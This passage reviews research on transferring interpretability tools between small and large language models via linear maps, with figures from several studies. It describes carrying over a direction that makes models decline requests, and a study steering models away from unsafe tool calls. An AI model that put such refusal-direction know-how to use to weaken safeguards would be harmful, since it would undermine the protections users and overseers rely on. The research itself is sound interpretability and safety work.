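Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how the choice of text affects transfer. They fitted linear maps between 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in both directions, and carried three tools across. These were a direction that makes a model decline requests, a direction that ranks possible answers by correctness, and a probe for whether a film review is positive. For the first two, they measured recovery, which is the carried tool's effect as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own tool:

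| Text used to fit the map | Declining requests | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, common misconceptions | Accuracy of review probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 82% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts relevant to the tool | 102% | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 58% |

Random directions carried through the first map had almost no effect on refusals. With only 16 relevant prompts of each kind, the refusal direction recovered 102% of the effect on average. The difference in model size hardly mattered for this direction, as one from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in a 70-billion-parameter model.

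Armstrong and colleagues say the text matters because of how they fit the maps. They use ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ to discourage large weights. Along each principal direction of the training activations, the map keeps a fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the sum of the activations' squared deviations from their average in that direction. It keeps 90% when $v = 9\lambda$, 10% when $v = \lambda/9$, and nothing when the activations never vary along the direction. A score based on this fraction requires no labels and predicted success well. For the direction that controls declining, average recovery was 99% for maps that scored at least 0.95 and 4% for maps that scored below 0.8.

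A failed transfer is weak evidence that the large model lacks a feature, unless researchers have checked that the map's training text covers that feature. Success after adding relevant prompts to that text is also less informative than it seems, because it can happen even if the two models share nothing except the distinction between the two groups of prompts that define the direction. The errors of a least-squares map are uncorrelated with every linear function of its input. If the small model's activations linearly identify the two groups, the errors average out within each group, and the map sends each group's average in the small model to its average in the large one. The transferred direction then nearly equals the one that researchers would have found directly in the large model.

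The 102% recovery mainly supports the concept reading, because it requires both models to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The 54% recovery from ordinary questions is better evidence for the linear reading, because that map had to place the direction correctly using other text.

### Other attempts to carry steering vectors

Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. The vectors made the larger model write in capitals, mention dogs or switch to French. On most of the multiple-choice tests of behaviour, the transferred vectors' effects correlated highly with those of the larger model's own vectors.

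Their more direct test doesn't show that the models share features. They used linear regression to predict the directions in the 2B model's SAE dictionary from those in the 9B model's, with 16,384 features in each. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But the regression pairs features by number, and feature 1 in one dictionary has no reason to correspond to feature 1 in the other. If each direction has length 1, as is usual, a regression with 3,584 predictors would leave an error of about $\sqrt{16{,}384-3{,}584}\approx113$ even for unrelated dictionaries. The error for the random matrices was probably larger only because their entries were larger.

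Maps between models can also work without activations. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted them to the vectors each model uses in its last step to score next tokens. In most cases, steering vectors carried from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. However, such a vector may work by directly promoting certain words. A vector for preferring immediate rewards, carried from the 8-billion model to the 3-billion model, pointed towards tokens such as "simpler" and "immediate". Its success could reflect a shared output vocabulary more than a shared internal feature.

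Safety researchers hope to use small models to find directions that make larger ones behave better. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred directions related to unsafe tool use from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to larger models in the same three families. Steering away from unsafe use lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls by 7.65 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model and by 35.15 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. In the third family, the researchers found no unsafe calls to reduce when choosing the steering strength, so they selected no protective setting.

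The size of the reduction depended on which language model judged the calls, ranging from about 12 to 39 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. In another test on that model, a control direction built from shuffled labels changed behaviour more than the carried direction did. A change in behaviour alone therefore does not show that the intended feature has carried over.

### How much of the larger model the features explain

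Suppose a small model has 10,000 features and a large one has 40,000, and 80% of the small model's features carry over. The 8,000 shared features make up 20% of the large model's:

$$\frac{0.8\times10{,}000}{40{,}000}=0.2$$

Even if every feature of the smaller model carried over, those features would make up only 25% of the larger model's. The subset claim can therefore be true while most of the larger model's features remain unknown. In practice, both totals depend on the SAEs. Zeng and colleagues found 433 interpretable features in their smallest model and 14,022 in their largest. Those counts would limit the share to about 3%, but the two models come from different families and the SAEs had different settings.

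Counting features also gives rare and common ones equal weight. If the 8,000 shared features are the most common of the 40,000, and use falls with rank as in the quantization model, with the exponent measured for Pythia, the shared features account for about 90% of all uses. A small model's features could therefore explain most of what a larger model does on ordinary text without including the rare features behind its new abilities.

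In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes the model continue its reasoning instead of rechecking its work. Vitenko then used linear maps to transfer the direction to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. With its strength tuned separately for each model, the direction shortened answers to 400 mathematics questions by 30% to 35% at every size. Random directions transferred in the same way made the answers longer.

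Vitenko also tested whether a tool for reading the small model's activations could read those of the larger models. One part of the tool describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from that description. The reconstructions explained 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33% in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B model. Mapping the larger models' activations into the small model's space and back, without the description, preserved 58% of the variance for the 8B model and 69% for the 30B model. The 30B model's residual stream is as wide as the small model's, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the loss for that model.

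The small model's reader also captured little of what distinguished the larger models, even though a direction from the small model could control a behaviour in them. The small and large models often differed in how likely they were to start rechecking at a given point, but this difference correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with differences between the reader's descriptions of their activations.

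### Behaviours that small models lack

Some representations are hard to find in small models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes probes for bindings, meaning which value a prompt has assigned to which item. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probes were at or barely above chance by the end of training. They did better in models with at least 1 billion parameters, where final accuracy was similar across sizes. The Pythia probes read only a middle layer, so the small models could have the information in other layers.

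The direction for correct answers that Armstrong and colleagues studied shows a similar gap on science questions. Choosing answers by this direction lowered accuracy from 37% to 34% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but raised it from 52% to 78% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 58% to 93% in Qwen2.5 72B. On questions about common misconceptions, the direction raised the Llama model's accuracy from 30% to 73%, so its apparent absence depends on the questions as well as the model. A researcher who tested only the smallest model, and only on science questions, might have concluded that no such direction exists.

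Additions like these are compatible with the subset claim, but they mean that researchers cannot study every behaviour of interest in a small model. For example, they could not have studied Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit in its smaller versions, which couldn't do the task.

### Studying larger models directly

Laboratories have responded by building tools for larger models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools for Gemma 3 models. It includes SAEs for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The project required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which is far beyond the resources of most academic groups. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), one reason for the release is that a more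 advanced model family should let researchers analyse more complex behaviour. Anthropic had already trained SAEs directly on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its production models, in 2024.

With Gemma Scope 2, researchers can start with a large model and check smaller ones afterwards. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used it to test whether automatically written labels for dictionary features hold across languages, scripts and rewordings. The study mainly used the 27-billion-parameter model, and its core result also held in the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter models. Experiments on the smallest of the three would have given the same core result with much less compute, but researchers could only learn this by comparing the models.

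Tests on small models have also revealed risks that larger models share. Vitenko's direction lowered accuracy on competition problems by 7.0 percentage points in the 1.7B model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the three larger ones. Testing the small model alone would have shown that shortening the reasoning was risky on hard problems, although the loss did not shrink steadily with size.

Findings about how models reach a decision call for more caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models of different designs and found an average CKA of 0.875 in layers before the models settle on an answer, and 0.274 in the layers after that. It concludes that findings about how models process input should generalise, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. However, the study compares designs rather than sizes, and CKA can be low even when one model contains all of another's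 features. Vitenko's direction worked about 70% of the way through each Qwen3 model, so at least some directions in fairly late layers carry over within a family.

How much work transfer saves also depends on the tool. Armstrong and colleagues could build the direction for declining requests in the receiving model itself with 16 prompts of each kind and get 97% of its full effect, so transferring it from another model saved little work. Transfer helped more when labelled examples were scarce. The transferred correctness direction for science questions helped about as much as 25 labelled questions. SAEs and Vitenko's reading tool take much more compute to train, so transferring them would save the most, but they lose far more of their quality in a larger model than simple directions do.

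If companies released small "analog" versions of their models, as *Position* proposes, outside researchers could find candidate features in them. But only people with access to the full model's activations could fit a map between the two models' activations and check that a feature is in the full model too.
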